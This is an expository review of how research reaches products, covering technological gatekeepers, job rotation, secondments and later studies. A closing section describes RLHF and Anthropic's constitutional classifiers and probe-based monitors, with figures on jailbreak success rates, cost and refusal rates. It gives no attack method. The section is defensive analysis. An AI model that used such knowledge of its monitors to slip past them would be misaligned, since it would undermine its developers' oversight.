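Job rotation has continued in Japan even though the conditions of the 1980s have ended. Eguchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2024), in *Moves Between Companies and Moves Within Companies*, used business-card records to follow about 400,000 workers of all kinds from 2014 to 2023. In an average month, 1.2 percent made a job change within their company that required a new card, and 0.43 percent changed employers.

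Employees now choose more of these moves themselves, according to the Recruit Works Institute's *Employee-Chosen Moves in Practice*. Companies advertise posts internally, and staff apply for the ones they want. The people who move are probably more willing as a result, but a laboratory can no longer count on the right person going. For example, if the heater team advertises for someone to help with the new coating, Ana might not apply.

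## Appointed gatekeepers and the effect of the internet, 1990–2017

By 1990 companies had started to treat gatekeeping as a job they could assign. Katz and Tushman's results for development projects seemed to support this. Allen maintained that management cannot create gatekeepers, and his slides on MIT OpenCourseWare still say so, but to test the claim he needed a company that had tried to create them.

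Nochur and Allen studied a major company whose corporate research center developed technology for its operating units. The company had formally assigned technical staff to transfer that technology to the units. They were liaisons, but the company wanted them to behave like gatekeepers.

The appointees had more contact with the research center and were more likely to adopt its new technologies in their own work, but they did not spread those technologies to the rest of the technical staff. This study tests transfer more directly than Katz and Tushman's because it examines whether people adopted a technology.

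Suppose the dishwasher company appoints Eva, a heater engineer, as its contact with Ana's laboratory. She visits every month and sees Ana dip the warm metal. She puts the coating on the heater she is designing, but the engineers at the next desks keep designing heaters without it.

The company could easily mistake this for success, since Eva's visits and her coated heater are easy to count, but it might gain little. In an invented example, 40 of the company's 200 engineers, or 20 percent, normally adopt a new result from the laboratory. The company appoints ten engineers, and 60 percent of those ten now adopt it. If the other 190 still adopt at the 20 percent rate, the total rises only to 44, or 22 percent. If each appointee had also won over two colleagues, there would be 64 adopters, or 32 percent.

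### Why the technology stopped with the appointees

Nochur and Allen's findings rule out the simplest explanations. The appointees were in closer touch with the center than other staff, so they had not neglected the assignment. They adopted the technology themselves, so it was not too difficult for them and had some use outside the laboratory. They were also better placed than a middleman like Carla, because they had used the technology they were supposed to spread.

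The appointment may not have caused even the half that worked. A manager who needs a contact for the research center will naturally pick somebody who already has friends there and enjoys trying new things. That person would stand out from colleagues with or without the title. Separating the effect of the appointment from the effect of who was chosen would require records of the same people before and after they got the job.

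Managers may have chosen people whom their colleagues did not consult, an easy mistake when selecting for outside contacts. Whelan, Teigland and colleagues interpret Nochur and Allen's result this way in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*. They attribute the failure mainly to appointees lacking the networking skills of people who become gatekeepers on their own.

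Levina and Vaast, in *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, cite the same study as evidence of a different shortage, that of people competent in several fields. This explanation fits the result less well, because the appointees knew enough to use technology from another part of the company. Levina and Vaast's own explanation concerns standing. They distinguish people nominated to span a boundary from those who do so in practice, and used two long field studies to examine how nominees come to fill the role in practice. One condition is that each group accepts the person as a legitimate participant in its work, even if only a marginal one, and senior management cannot secure that acceptance by granting a title.

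They illustrate the gap with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The manager in charge of the flight was required to connect NASA's units, but she ignored important requests from engineers that had not come through the proper channels. They also point to earlier research in which people who served two groups found their roles in conflict and burned out. Some withdrew into one group, as Eva would if she became the laboratory's friend and was no longer much use to the heater team.

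Lack of time would produce the same pattern as lack of trust. Eva gets a better heater by using the coating herself, but if she spends an afternoon showing a colleague how to apply it, his heater improves while she falls behind on her own. Haas cites research showing that communicating new knowledge takes time and effort, and that boundary spanners can do it only if there are enough staff to free them for it. Some managers also regard such activity as unfocused or out of control. If a company appoints Eva without changing her workload or her appraisal, she has a reason to visit the laboratory but no reason to teach her colleagues.

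Allen's explanation, that the role cannot be assigned at all, is the most pessimistic. To support it, a study would have to find that appointees fail even when their colleagues trust them and their managers give them time. Comparing appointees with everyone else cannot show this. A company could learn more by asking engineers whom they go to when they are stuck, appointing some of those people along with some whom managers prefer, and giving half of each group a day a week for the work. If only the trusted appointees with a free day spread the technology, appointment can work when the appointee has both colleagues' trust and time for the role.

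Appointed gatekeepers may also need time to become effective. Haas notes that the skills involved can be slow to emerge in new projects, and Whelan and colleagues report that the early studies seldom found gatekeepers with less than five years in the organisation. A company that evaluates its appointees after one year may therefore be judging them too early. The same caution applies to the networks of ethics or safety contacts that some AI companies have appointed in their product teams.

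### The case against a formal role

Macdonald and Williams, writing soon after Nochur and Allen, gave another reason to doubt that a job description could capture what gatekeepers do. According to Haas, they found in their 1993 article that gatekeepers look for information primarily for their own use. Whelan and colleagues cite the pair's 1994 article as showing that gatekeepers are also keen to share it selectively with colleagues they know can use it. Gatekeepers' contacts are mostly acquaintances, cultivated for a specific purpose, and much of their skill is knowing who is working on what.

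This helps explain the half of Nochur and Allen's result that looked like success. The appointees found technology they could use and used it, as a gatekeeper would, but they lacked the second interest, or the knowledge of who else might benefit. Appointing someone to search on behalf of 50 colleagues may even make the searching worse, because that person has to guess whether a find will be useful to them, whereas an engineer looking for her own answer knows when she has found it.

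Macdonald (1995) made a broader criticism in *Learning to Change*. He argued that managers who wanted their organisations to change devoted much attention to formal ways of bringing in outside information, although much of the information that mattered came through informal contacts between individuals. He left open what managers should do about this.

Much of this describes people who were already good at the job. It gives a manager reason to leave them alone and to doubt that giving others the title will produce more of them. The argument also covers only information from outside the company, which nobody inside can order anyone to supply. A research center and an operating unit, however, share an employer that can require both to take part.

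### Two laboratories with web access

When Allen first described gatekeepers, engineers who wanted to learn about work done elsewhere had to read journals or ask someone they knew. By the 2000s they could use a search engine. Eoin Whelan of the University of Limerick and his colleagues suspected that gatekeepers might have disappeared, and looked for them in two groups of medical device engineers in Ireland.

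Whelan, Donnellan and Golden (2009), in *Analyzing R&D Knowledge Flows In The Flat World*, studied the smaller group in the autumn of 2007. Its 42 members designed catheters and similar devices for other companies. The larger group, studied in early 2008, had 76 members and belonged to an American multinational. The paper by Whelan, Teigland and colleagues and *Web-enabled boundary spanners and their role in the knowledge flow network*, by Whelan, Donnellan and colleagues (2009), both cover this larger group, so the three papers describe two laboratories in total.

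The method was the same in both. An online questionnaire asked everyone which colleagues they discussed technical issues with at least once a week, as Allen had asked. It also asked how often they used personal contacts outside the company, the internet and academic publications. About nine in ten people answered. The researchers kept only the links that both people had reported, so that nobody could appear central by exaggerating their contacts. In the larger group, 64 percent of the reported links were confirmed by both people.

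They then identified the gatekeepers using Katz and Tushman's rule. People in the top fifth only for outside sources were "external stars", and those in the top fifth only for internal conversations were "internal stars". The larger group had four gatekeepers, ten external stars, ten internal stars and 46 others. The smaller group had two gatekeepers.

Whelan and colleagues concluded that the gatekeeper role had split between people who searched the outside world for information and largely different people who spread it internally. In the larger group, nine of the 14 people with the most outside communication had fewer internal conversations than average. Four of the 14 were gatekeepers, who by definition talked a great deal with colleagues inside, so nearly all of the nine must have been among the other ten, the external stars.

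Access to the web had clearly not turned everybody into a searcher. In the smaller group, the heaviest users of outside sources differed from everyone else as follows:

| Source used at least once a day | Heaviest users of outside sources | Rest of the group |
|---|---|---|
| The web | 89% | 10% |
| Personal contacts outside the company | 67% | 3% |
| Academic journals | 22% | 0% |

Some of this gap is built in, because the researchers selected the people in the first column for their use of these sources. The right-hand column, which covers the remaining engineers, is more informative. Although everyone had a computer and a search engine, only about one in ten of these engineers looked for outside knowledge on the web every day. One external star remarked that some colleagues could walk into a room covered with news of the latest technology and not notice it.

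In the larger of the two groups, 79 percent of those with the most outside communication used the web daily, but only 21 percent consulted an outside contact daily. That second share was three times as high in the smaller group. The smaller firm designed devices for other companies and relied heavily on suppliers, which may explain the difference.

### How an idea travelled from one specialist to another

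Harada (2003) had earlier found a similar split at a Japanese machine tool firm and inferred from the statistics that information passed from one group to the other. Whelan and colleagues objected that a map of conversations can show that a keen searcher talks to a popular colleague, but not what they tell each other. They therefore interviewed 21 people from their own two groups.

One external star said that searching the web took a lot of time on top of her ordinary work. If she found something she could not use, she said, she told Dan, a well-connected colleague who knew what everyone was working on and could ask whether anybody wanted it. An internal star in the same group, whom the researchers call Chris, said that he knew a little about many things, while specialists in bonding or balloons might not see what a discovery would mean for somebody else.

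Chris gave the example of a colleague who had heard that the toothpaste industry was using a new plastic for its containers and hoped it would make catheters more flexible. Several prototypes failed. When the colleague asked for advice, Chris noticed that one prototype had been made with an unusual technique. He suggested trying it for crimping stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. Although the plastic never worked as hoped, the technique worked for stents and led to a patent application.

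A search engine could have found the plastic, but it would not have led anyone to the stents, because nobody was looking for a stent technique in a failed catheter. Chris's contribution resembles what Allen called translation, except that Chris had little contact with outside sources and needed a colleague to bring him the material.

The internal stars had also learned how to get their colleagues' attention. Many people in the larger group read only the first two or three lines of an email before deciding whether to delete it, so an internal star began with a couple of sentences on why the attachment mattered to that particular reader. If it did matter, the two met to discuss it. In the smaller group, engineers complained about "email jockeys" who forwarded everything to everybody and whose messages nobody read. An appointed gatekeeper could easily become one if her managers measure how much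 she circulates.

The web had added the task of checking information, which the earlier gatekeeper studies had not discussed. Medical devices are heavily regulated, and a company may have to show an inspector where its information came from. Project managers in the smaller group could find the American regulator's guidance on quality themselves, but took it to a quality specialist before acting on it.

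### Whether the internet split the role

The interviews make the chain believable. The claim that the internet created it is much weaker. Whelan and colleagues compare their 5 or 6 percent of gatekeepers with Allen's early laboratories, where he had put the figure at almost 20 percent because the internal stars were nearly always external stars too. But Katz and Tushman, whose rule they used, had already found a much lower figure in the 1970s:

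| | People | Gatekeepers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Tushman's American site, 1970s | 345 | about 20 | 6% |
| Smaller Irish group, 2007 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Larger Irish group, 2008 | 76 | 4 | 6% of those who answered |

In all three laboratories, the share of people who qualify as gatekeepers is close to the 4 percent expected if internal and outside contact were unrelated. By this measure, the role was as divided before the web as after it. The comparison is rough because Katz and Tushman counted only conversations with outsiders, while the Irish questionnaires also covered websites and journals. Even so, the change of definition alone could explain a fall from 20 percent to 6 percent.

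The best evidence for an effect of the internet is the external star's own account that the amount of material left her less time for colleagues. But she may also have been new. Both external stars interviewed in the larger group had finished their doctorates within the previous two years, and recent graduates tend to know the latest research and few of their colleagues. Some external stars may have become gatekeepers five years later. Taylor followed one laboratory for five years and could have seen such a change, which would not show up in a single questionnaire.

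Whelan and colleagues did not measure whether either group performed better because of this division of labour. They advise giving external stars time to search and priority for conferences, putting internal stars on several projects so that they meet more people, and connecting the two. The advice follows sensibly from the interviews, but nobody had tried it and compared the results.

If they are right, appointing gatekeepers becomes more manageable. Nochur and Allen's appointees looked rather like external stars, with many contacts outside the company but little influence inside it. A company could ask Eva to take what she finds to Ben, whom the heater team already consults, without expecting her to persuade anyone. This takes two people instead of one, and the warm metal could be forgotten in the extra conversation between them.

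### Gatekeepers and shepherds

ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter (2017), in *Making a marriage of materials*, asked whether people do better to specialise or to take on several of these tasks. They interviewed research scientists and engineers and then surveyed a large number of them. They separated three kinds of effort: searching for knowledge outside the company, assimilating it so that colleagues understand it, and promoting its use.

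In this study, the two combinations that mattered most were the gatekeeper, who searches for outside ideas and assimilates them, and the "shepherd", who assimilates and promotes them. Assimilating an idea means adapting it to what the company already knows, and promoting it means steering it through the meetings where managers decide which ideas go ahead. The survey supported the prediction that both combinations are associated with better innovation performance, because assimilating ideas makes searching for them and promoting them more valuable.

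Suppose Ana first heard of her coating in a university chemist's talk. She acts as a gatekeeper when she explains the chemistry to her laboratory in terms of heating elements. Somebody later acts as a shepherd by reformulating the coating for the factory's oven and persuading the heater team's managers to pay for a trial. Katz and Tushman's gatekeepers did not have to do this later work to qualify, but it may be more important than gatekeeping for getting research into products.

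This result seems to conflict with the Irish interviews. Whelan and colleagues thought a specialist searcher could leave the explaining to someone else, while ter Wal and colleagues found that searching was worth more to people who also did some of the explaining. Both could be true, because ter Wal and colleagues studied individuals' innovation performance. Someone who passes every good idea to a colleague may look unproductive in a survey of individuals even if the group would do worse without her.

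As with Katz and Tushman's gatekeepers, success may also come first, since colleagues and managers listen more readily to a scientist whose recent ideas have worked.

ter Wal, writing for Imperial College Business School, is doubtful about scouts who introduce an idea and move on. He thinks the knowledge is then most likely to be lost, and wants companies to train people to integrate outside ideas and champion them. Training assumes that people can learn at least part of the role. He also describes obstacles that would defeat a well-chosen appointee. Managers tend to be sceptical of ideas with no immediate value to their own department. One employee received an offer of membership in a prestigious professional society, and his or her line manager did not think it important enough to include in the performance appraisal.

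Some organisations deal with this by attaching people to a project from start to finish, so that someone who contributed only the first hint still shares in the reward. In the dishwasher company, Eva would get credit when another engineer's coated heater went on sale, provided somebody had recorded that the idea came through her.

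## Later tests of rotation and boundary spanning, 2005–2026

In most earlier studies of rotation, managers had chosen who moved, so it was hard to separate the effect of a move from the reasons for it. Since 2005, a few researchers have reduced this problem by arranging moves as part of an experiment or by comparing similar groups before and after a change.

### When a group takes up a newcomer's method

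In *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) ran an experiment in which small groups folded paper sailboats. One member then moved to another group, bringing a routine that was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the one the receiving group already used. The researchers also varied whether the two groups shared a superordinate identity, meaning that members of both thought of themselves as part of one larger group.

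Groups were more likely to adopt a newcomer's routine that was better than their own when they shared an identity with the newcomer.

The groups adopted good routines from a fellow member more readily than bad ones. Kane's explanation is that people consider an idea more carefully when it comes from someone who shares their group identity. According to Kane's research page, *knowledge transfer*, most psychologists had thought that a shared identity led people to adopt their group's opinions blindly, which would have made the groups as likely to pick up bad routines as good ones.

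Kane (2010), in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, used a similar experiment to test when shared identity matters most. A routine whose advantages were hard to see was more likely to pass between groups that shared an identity than between groups that did not. Shared identity made less difference when the advantages were obvious.

Ana's coating has merits of both kinds. If the heater engineers see it shed limescale, they may want it no matter who brings it. Her advice to dip the metal while it is warm is harder to appreciate, because a heater coated cold looks just as good at first and peels only weeks later. Until then the engineers have to take her word, and they will probably do so more readily if they see her as part of the team.

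The experiments differ greatly from work in a company. A group folding paper boats can easily try a new routine and drop it again, and the newcomer leaves no unfinished research behind. But the experiments do reproduce the central event of rotation, because somebody brings a method to a new group and the researchers record whether the group uses it. They are good evidence that identity can affect adoption, though they cannot show how much it would matter in a factory.

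### Sending an insider out and back

A researcher from the laboratory has to win acceptance in the receiving group. The group can avoid this difficulty by sending one of its own members to the laboratory on secondment, a temporary assignment to another organisation or department. Roberts described this method in his lectures.

In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019) studied secondments to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds nonmedical research. The NSF borrows academics from their universities, usually for one or two years, to oversee the review of grant proposals. These "rotators" made up 28 percent of its scientific workforce in 2016, and almost all return to their home universities.

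Kolympiris et al. tested whether rotators' colleagues who stayed behind benefited from the secondment. They took colleagues who had received no NSF money in the five years before it and matched them with similar academics in similar departments that had no rotator. The strictest version of this comparison covered 431 academics. In the five years after the rotator returned, the colleagues raised an average of $201,505 in new NSF grants, against $69,169 for the matched academics. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the gain at $138,367 per colleague.

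Most of the extra money arrived in the second and third years after the rotator's return. This fits the interviews, in which rotators said they had helped colleagues with applications in the second and third funding rounds. They pointed colleagues to subjects the NSF wanted to fund, suggested how to present a proposal to reviewers, and explained the procedure. One recalled telling people to aim a proposal "a little different" or to pick another programme.

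Kolympiris and colleagues concluded from further tests and the interviews that knowledge was a more likely explanation than favouritism by NSF staff towards the departments of people they had worked with. The agency has rules against such favouritism, some of which continue to bind rotators after they leave. The researchers also argue that academics become rotators because they are curious about the NSF or want to influence their field, not because their colleagues need help with grants.

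The comparison has two weaknesses. Researchers who compare changes in two groups usually check that the groups had similar trends beforehand, but that check is uninformative here because the sample was limited to academics who had received no NSF income for five years. Also, although the sample has hundreds of academics, it includes colleagues of at most 37 rotators. Colleagues in the same department share a rotator and many other circumstances, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

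The gain to each colleague rose by about $13,000 for each additional year the rotator had worked at the university. It was also larger when rotator and colleague worked on similar topics, and a longer stay at the NSF seemed to give rotators more to pass on. These results fit Kane's experiments, because long-serving members of a department are more likely to share an identity with the people around them, though they are also easier to find and may know more.

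However, long acquaintance does not seem essential. Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020), in *The value of insiders as mentors*, studied new assistant professors, who had not had long to get to know anyone. Within two years of a rotator's return, they too had more research money than academics in three comparison groups and were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants.

The study covers people who went out to fetch knowledge, so it is closer to the case of a heater engineer who spends a year in Ana's laboratory than to Ana's move to the factory. The knowledge was also unusually welcome, because academics want grants and can improve a proposal without stopping a production line. Product engineers who return from a laboratory with an unfamiliar method may find their colleagues less eager to use it.

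### Inventors who had worked at a research centre

IMEC is a microelectronics research centre in Leuven, Belgium, that works on technology three to ten years before industry needs it. Companies that pay to become partners can send their own researchers to work in its laboratories. In 2010 it had 344 visiting researchers from industry.

Cassiman, Arts and Veugelers (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, used patents to find out who benefited. They traced inventors named on IMEC's patents who were later named on a company's patents while working outside IMEC. They found 62 of these "boundary crossing inventors", who had contributed to 221 company patents. For comparison, they took 868 other company patents that cited IMEC's work and so concerned similar technology. Both sets included patents from IMEC partners and from other companies.

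Their main measure was how often later patents cited each patent, a common indicator of a technology's value. At partner companies, patents with a crossing inventor received between 46 and 94 percent more citations than patents from non-partner companies without one. At non-partner companies, having a crossing inventor made no clear difference. In simple averages over three years, crossing inventors' patents collected 4.25 citations each at partner companies and 1.44 at non-partner companies.

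Partners also seem to have kept developing their technology, since a larger share of the citations to their patents came from their own later patents. When crossing inventors worked at other companies, their employers built on the resulting patents less than usual. *Mind the gap* (Cassiman, Veugelers and Arts, 2018), the published version of the study, concludes that mobile inventors carry and translate the research, while the partnership supplies the commitment, resources and incentives to use it. It also reports that the combination was particularly important when a technology built on earlier science.

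This result has at least two other possible explanations. Partners receive licences to use technology from the programmes they join, so a crossing inventor at a non-partner company may know exactly how to use the technology but not be allowed to. The inventors may also have had different standing in the two kinds of company. A partner's crossing inventor could be its own employee, back from a stay in Leuven, much like an NSF rotator. Cassiman and colleagues think that the other companies had mostly hired people away from IMEC, and such a hire is more like a stranger with an unfamiliar routine. The patents cannot show which explanation matters most.

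The partners might also have sent their best people, though IMEC's managers doubted this because companies don't like to share their most valuable staff with competitors. Cassiman and colleagues found that the earlier patents of 19 visiting inventors were no better than comparable patents from the same companies, but with only 19 inventors, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

IMEC's setting is closer to a product team than the NSF's, because the inventors carried research into companies that meant to sell something. But a company may build on its own patent without ever bringing the result to market, so the IMEC evidence doesn't show whether the research reached the market as a product.

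### When developers get a different boss

Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022), in *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation*, used the internal records of a large technology company that they call StarCo. Its employees had submitted more than 60,000 inventions over 30 years. For inventions on which StarCo had applied for a patent, the records showed whether the company had used them in a product or whether they had become part of an essential industry standard. About 23 percent met at least one of these conditions. This figure is very nearly a transfer rate, although it leaves out inventions that StarCo did not try to patent.

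StarCo had a central research laboratory, and each business unit had its own developers. In the mid-2000s the company put most of the developers under a single central unit to create technology that several product lines could share. This changed who had authority over their work, but few if any of them changed location. Some development stayed with the business units, so Yang and colleagues could compare the two groups over the four years before the reorganization and the four years after.

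After the reorganisation, inventions from the centralised groups became 7 to 14 percentage points less likely to be used, relative to those from groups that stayed with their business units. StarCo's head of research told the study's researchers that people in the central unit had developed "features that no product really at the end of the day used". The drop was greatest for technology that customers could see, such as user interfaces, where developers most need to know what a particular product's buyers want.

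The company did get some of what it wanted. Yang and colleagues compared the titles of new inventions with those of earlier ones and found that the centralised groups' inventions became less repetitive relative to those of other groups. Patent staff also found earlier StarCo inventions less often when they checked whether a new one was original.

Less duplication may explain part of the fall in the share of inventions used. Suppose three business units each invent a water sensor and put it in a product, so all three inventions are used. A central unit then invents one sensor for all three products and two other devices that nobody wants. The share of inventions in use has fallen from 100 to 33 percent, but every product still has a sensor. StarCo's records counted an invention as used if it was in at least one product, so an invention used in ten products counted the same as an invention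 used in one. The complaint about unused features suggests there was also a real loss, but the percentages probably overstate it.

StarCo tended to centralise developers whose technology could serve several products and leave those whose work was specific to one. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on inventions that were more alike, including one set restricted to hardware components, where the drop was largest. This makes it less likely that the type of technology accounts for the whole result, though they do not claim to have proved the cause.

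This study has the most relevant outcome of those since 2005, but it concerns a different kind of move. StarCo's developers stopped reporting to product managers and joined a central unit but kept their desks, whereas a researcher who joins a product team changes desks and often managers too. The result suggests that the reporting line matters separately from location. Morton had thought that a shared building could make up for separate management, but at StarCo, staying in the same place was apparently not enough to keep the central unit's developers in touch with what the products needed.

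### Dividing attention between two sides

A person who works for two groups also has to decide how to divide their time. Carla could spend one week only in Ana's laboratory and the next only with the heater team, or she could keep up with both all the time. Concentrating on one group at a time lets her take in a lot of information quickly, while keeping up with both lets her check an idea against the other side's needs before she gets attached to it.

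In *A Temporal Perspective on Boundary Spanning*, Zobel, Falcke and Comello followed 76 people through a six-month programme in 2018 in which ten energy utilities and 15 startups looked for ways to work together. The participants met four times, for a week each time, and went home in between. At the end of each meeting and each period at home, the researchers asked them which other companies and which units of their own company they had dealt with closely, and how much knowledge they had passed on to their employer.

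To measure switching, Zobel and colleagues subtracted the number of internal contacts from the number of external ones in each period, took the change from one period to the next, and divided it by the total number of contacts:

switching = |(external − internal) now − (external − internal) before| / total contacts

Someone who deals closely with four outside companies and one unit at home during a gathering, and with one company and four units afterwards, goes from 3 to −3 (companies minus units). Dividing that change of 6 by the five contacts gives a score of 1.2. Someone who goes from three companies and two units to two companies and three units scores 0.4.

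Overall, people reported passing on somewhat less knowledge when they switched more strongly, but this relationship could have been due to chance (p = 0.108). It was clearly negative when participants spent much of their time with the other kind of company, as when a startup's staff dealt mainly with utilities. It was also clearly negative in the second half of the programme, when conversations had moved from finding partners to solving technical problems. Strong switching also seemed to do more harm when the knowledge lay outside a person's own specialties, but this result disappeared when the researchers tested all three conditions together.

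One startup's chief executive described coming home from a gathering with a plan and trying to persuade people who had not been there. As soon as they raised an objection, the plan needed rethinking, and the discussion with the outside company had to start again. Another chief executive regularly reported back during the week itself, because waiting until later would widen the gap with the team.

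Zobel and colleagues had expected strong switching to have advantages too, especially early on, when the job is mostly to collect information and pass it to the right person. The estimates were slightly positive in the first weeks and between similar companies, but not by enough to rule out chance. The evidence for disadvantages is therefore stronger than the evidence for advantages.

The study measured how completely participants changed their focus on each trip. Because everyone in the programme travelled on the same dates, the results cannot show whether trips should be more or less frequent. Participants also judged for themselves how much knowledge they had passed on, and a person who reports home every day may feel that he is transferring a great deal, whether or not anybody uses it.

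Participants kept their jobs and dealt with other companies, so the programme is a better model for a liaison than for a researcher who joins a product team. If the results carry over, Ana should stay in regular contact with her laboratory during her year at the factory, especially once the easy questions have been answered. Neglecting one side may do her less harm, since she and the heater engineers work for the same company. But a chemist and a production engineer can differ as much in their assumptions as a startup and a utility.

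### Spreading an answer beyond the person who asked

Nochur and Allen's appointees used the research centre's technology themselves but did not spread it. A study of 457 engineers in different units of one engineering firm helps explain why some people do spread what they learn. The researchers mapped who exchanged knowledge with whom and related these exchanges to how well the units combined their expertise, according to *Which employees help different business units learn from each other?*, a summary from the Journal of Management Studies, which published the study.

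Contacts across units were not enough by themselves. The people who made a difference to whole units also knew what their own colleagues were good at, which the researchers call meta-knowledge, and were inclined to act without being asked. In the summary's example, a coastal engineer asks an ecologist for advice on a bid. Rather than just answering, the ecologist realises that two colleagues have recently done similar projects and brings them in. The coastal engineer then passes on what she has learned to others in her unit who have the same problem.

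Both people in this example need to know their own unit well, which is a problem for a researcher who has just joined a product team. On her first day at the factory, Ana knows whom to ask in the laboratory but not which heater engineer is struggling with corrosion. A heater engineer returning from the laboratory already knows who needs the answer. The NSF rotators were also returning to their own organizations, which may be another reason why those who had been at their universities longer helped their colleagues more.

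The researchers suggest that companies either train people who already have many contacts to learn more about their colleagues' expertise, or choose people who have both the knowledge and the initiative. Training seems less certain to work, since it can teach people what their colleagues know but may not make a reluctant person speak up. The setting resembles a product company in that all the engineers worked for the same employer on real projects. However, they stayed in their own units, and units that already cooperate well may give their members more chances to learn who knows what.

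### The studies compared

The table gives the most relevant study for each arrangement. Only the first row comes from an experiment.

| Arrangement | Best study | Outcome measured | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member joins another group and brings a method | Kane and colleagues | Whether the group adopted the method | Better methods adopted more often if the groups shared an identity |
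| An employee goes to another organisation and comes back | Kolympiris and colleagues | Colleagues' grants from that organisation | Up by about $138,000 per colleague over five years |
| An inventor moves between a research centre and a company | Cassiman and colleagues | Citations to the company's patents | Up at partner companies, no clear change at others |
| Developers report to a central unit instead of a business unit | Yang and colleagues | Use of inventions in products or essential standards | Down by 7 to 14 percentage points |
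| A boundary spanner switches focus strongly between two sides | Zobel and colleagues | The person's own report of knowledge passed on | Down between dissimilar companies and in later stages, otherwise unclear |
| A boundary spanner knows colleagues' expertise and takes the initiative | Journal of Management Studies | How well units combined their knowledge | Up |

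## How safety methods reached AI products, 2012–2026

In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012), Spector, Norvig and Petrov of Google described an arrangement meant to make most handovers from research to product unnecessary. They reported that Google's researchers usually wrote production code, or something close to it, "from day one", and that a single team typically explored an idea, wrote and maintained the software, and helped to run the resulting service. They thought this removed most of the risk in moving technology from research to engineering.

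Moore had made a similar choice at Intel when he put research on the production line, but he had to accept that experiments and production would interfere with each other. A web company can try a new system on a small share of its users and withdraw it the same day.

Even at Google, researchers handed some of their work to other teams. The research group ran Google Translate and Voice Search itself, but YouTube's engineers turned its methods for recognising audio and video clips into a product. YouTube's recommendation system moved the other way, from engineering groups to a research team that could give it more time. Most often, though, product teams produced new research while solving their own problems.

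Spector and colleagues admitted that researchers so close to a product can easily miss new developments elsewhere, and that the arrangement probably favours small improvements. They gave no figure for how much of Google's research reached its products. They suggested that other technology companies might find the model interesting. AI developers work in some similar ways, though that doesn't show they copied Google.

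In 2012 a small team could build and launch a service. Now a safety method usually has to work with a large model that many products share and that other people train and run. Those people are a receiving group in the old sense, with their own limits on cost and delay. Users wanted better translations, but they have little reason to ask for a safety filter, since they mostly notice one when it refuses something harmless.

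### Training on human preferences

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took about four and a half years to get one of the best-known safety methods into a product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips, some of them of a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. From the answers, a program called a reward model learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicts people's choices:

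P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. The researchers then trained the robot to earn higher scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's researchers later applied the method to text. In January 2022 the company made the resulting language models, called InstructGPT, the default for customers who built software on its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

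Product staff had a commercial reason to want this method because it made the models more useful as well as better behaved. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. The main technical problem was that the models lost some ability on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered much of it by mixing in some of the original training data.

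Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper, which had six authors, and the InstructGPT paper. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI between the two. He later joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and co-wrote its classifier paper. He may have carried a good deal of know-how between the three companies, but author lists cannot show how much.

### Anthropic's classifiers

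Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The classifiers are separate programs that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block content on topics such as making chemical weapons. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block, then use it to generate example conversations to train the classifiers.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help it should refuse, from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the cost and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic still began using classifiers of this kind with Claude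 Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months after the paper on the first version.

Anthropic later cut the cost in two steps. It made the software more efficient and had a small classifier screen all conversations, so that a larger one had to read only the suspicious ones. It then replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

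p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

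They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

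The compute a two-stage system uses per conversation is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the system uses about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The probe in the fourth system used almost no compute and passed on 5.5 percent of traffic, so that system uses about 0.055 units, an eighth as much as the third.

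The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reports an 87 percent drop by comparing 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. But the older figure was an increase in refusals, which Anthropic had described as not statistically significant. In the newer comparison, the first system refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

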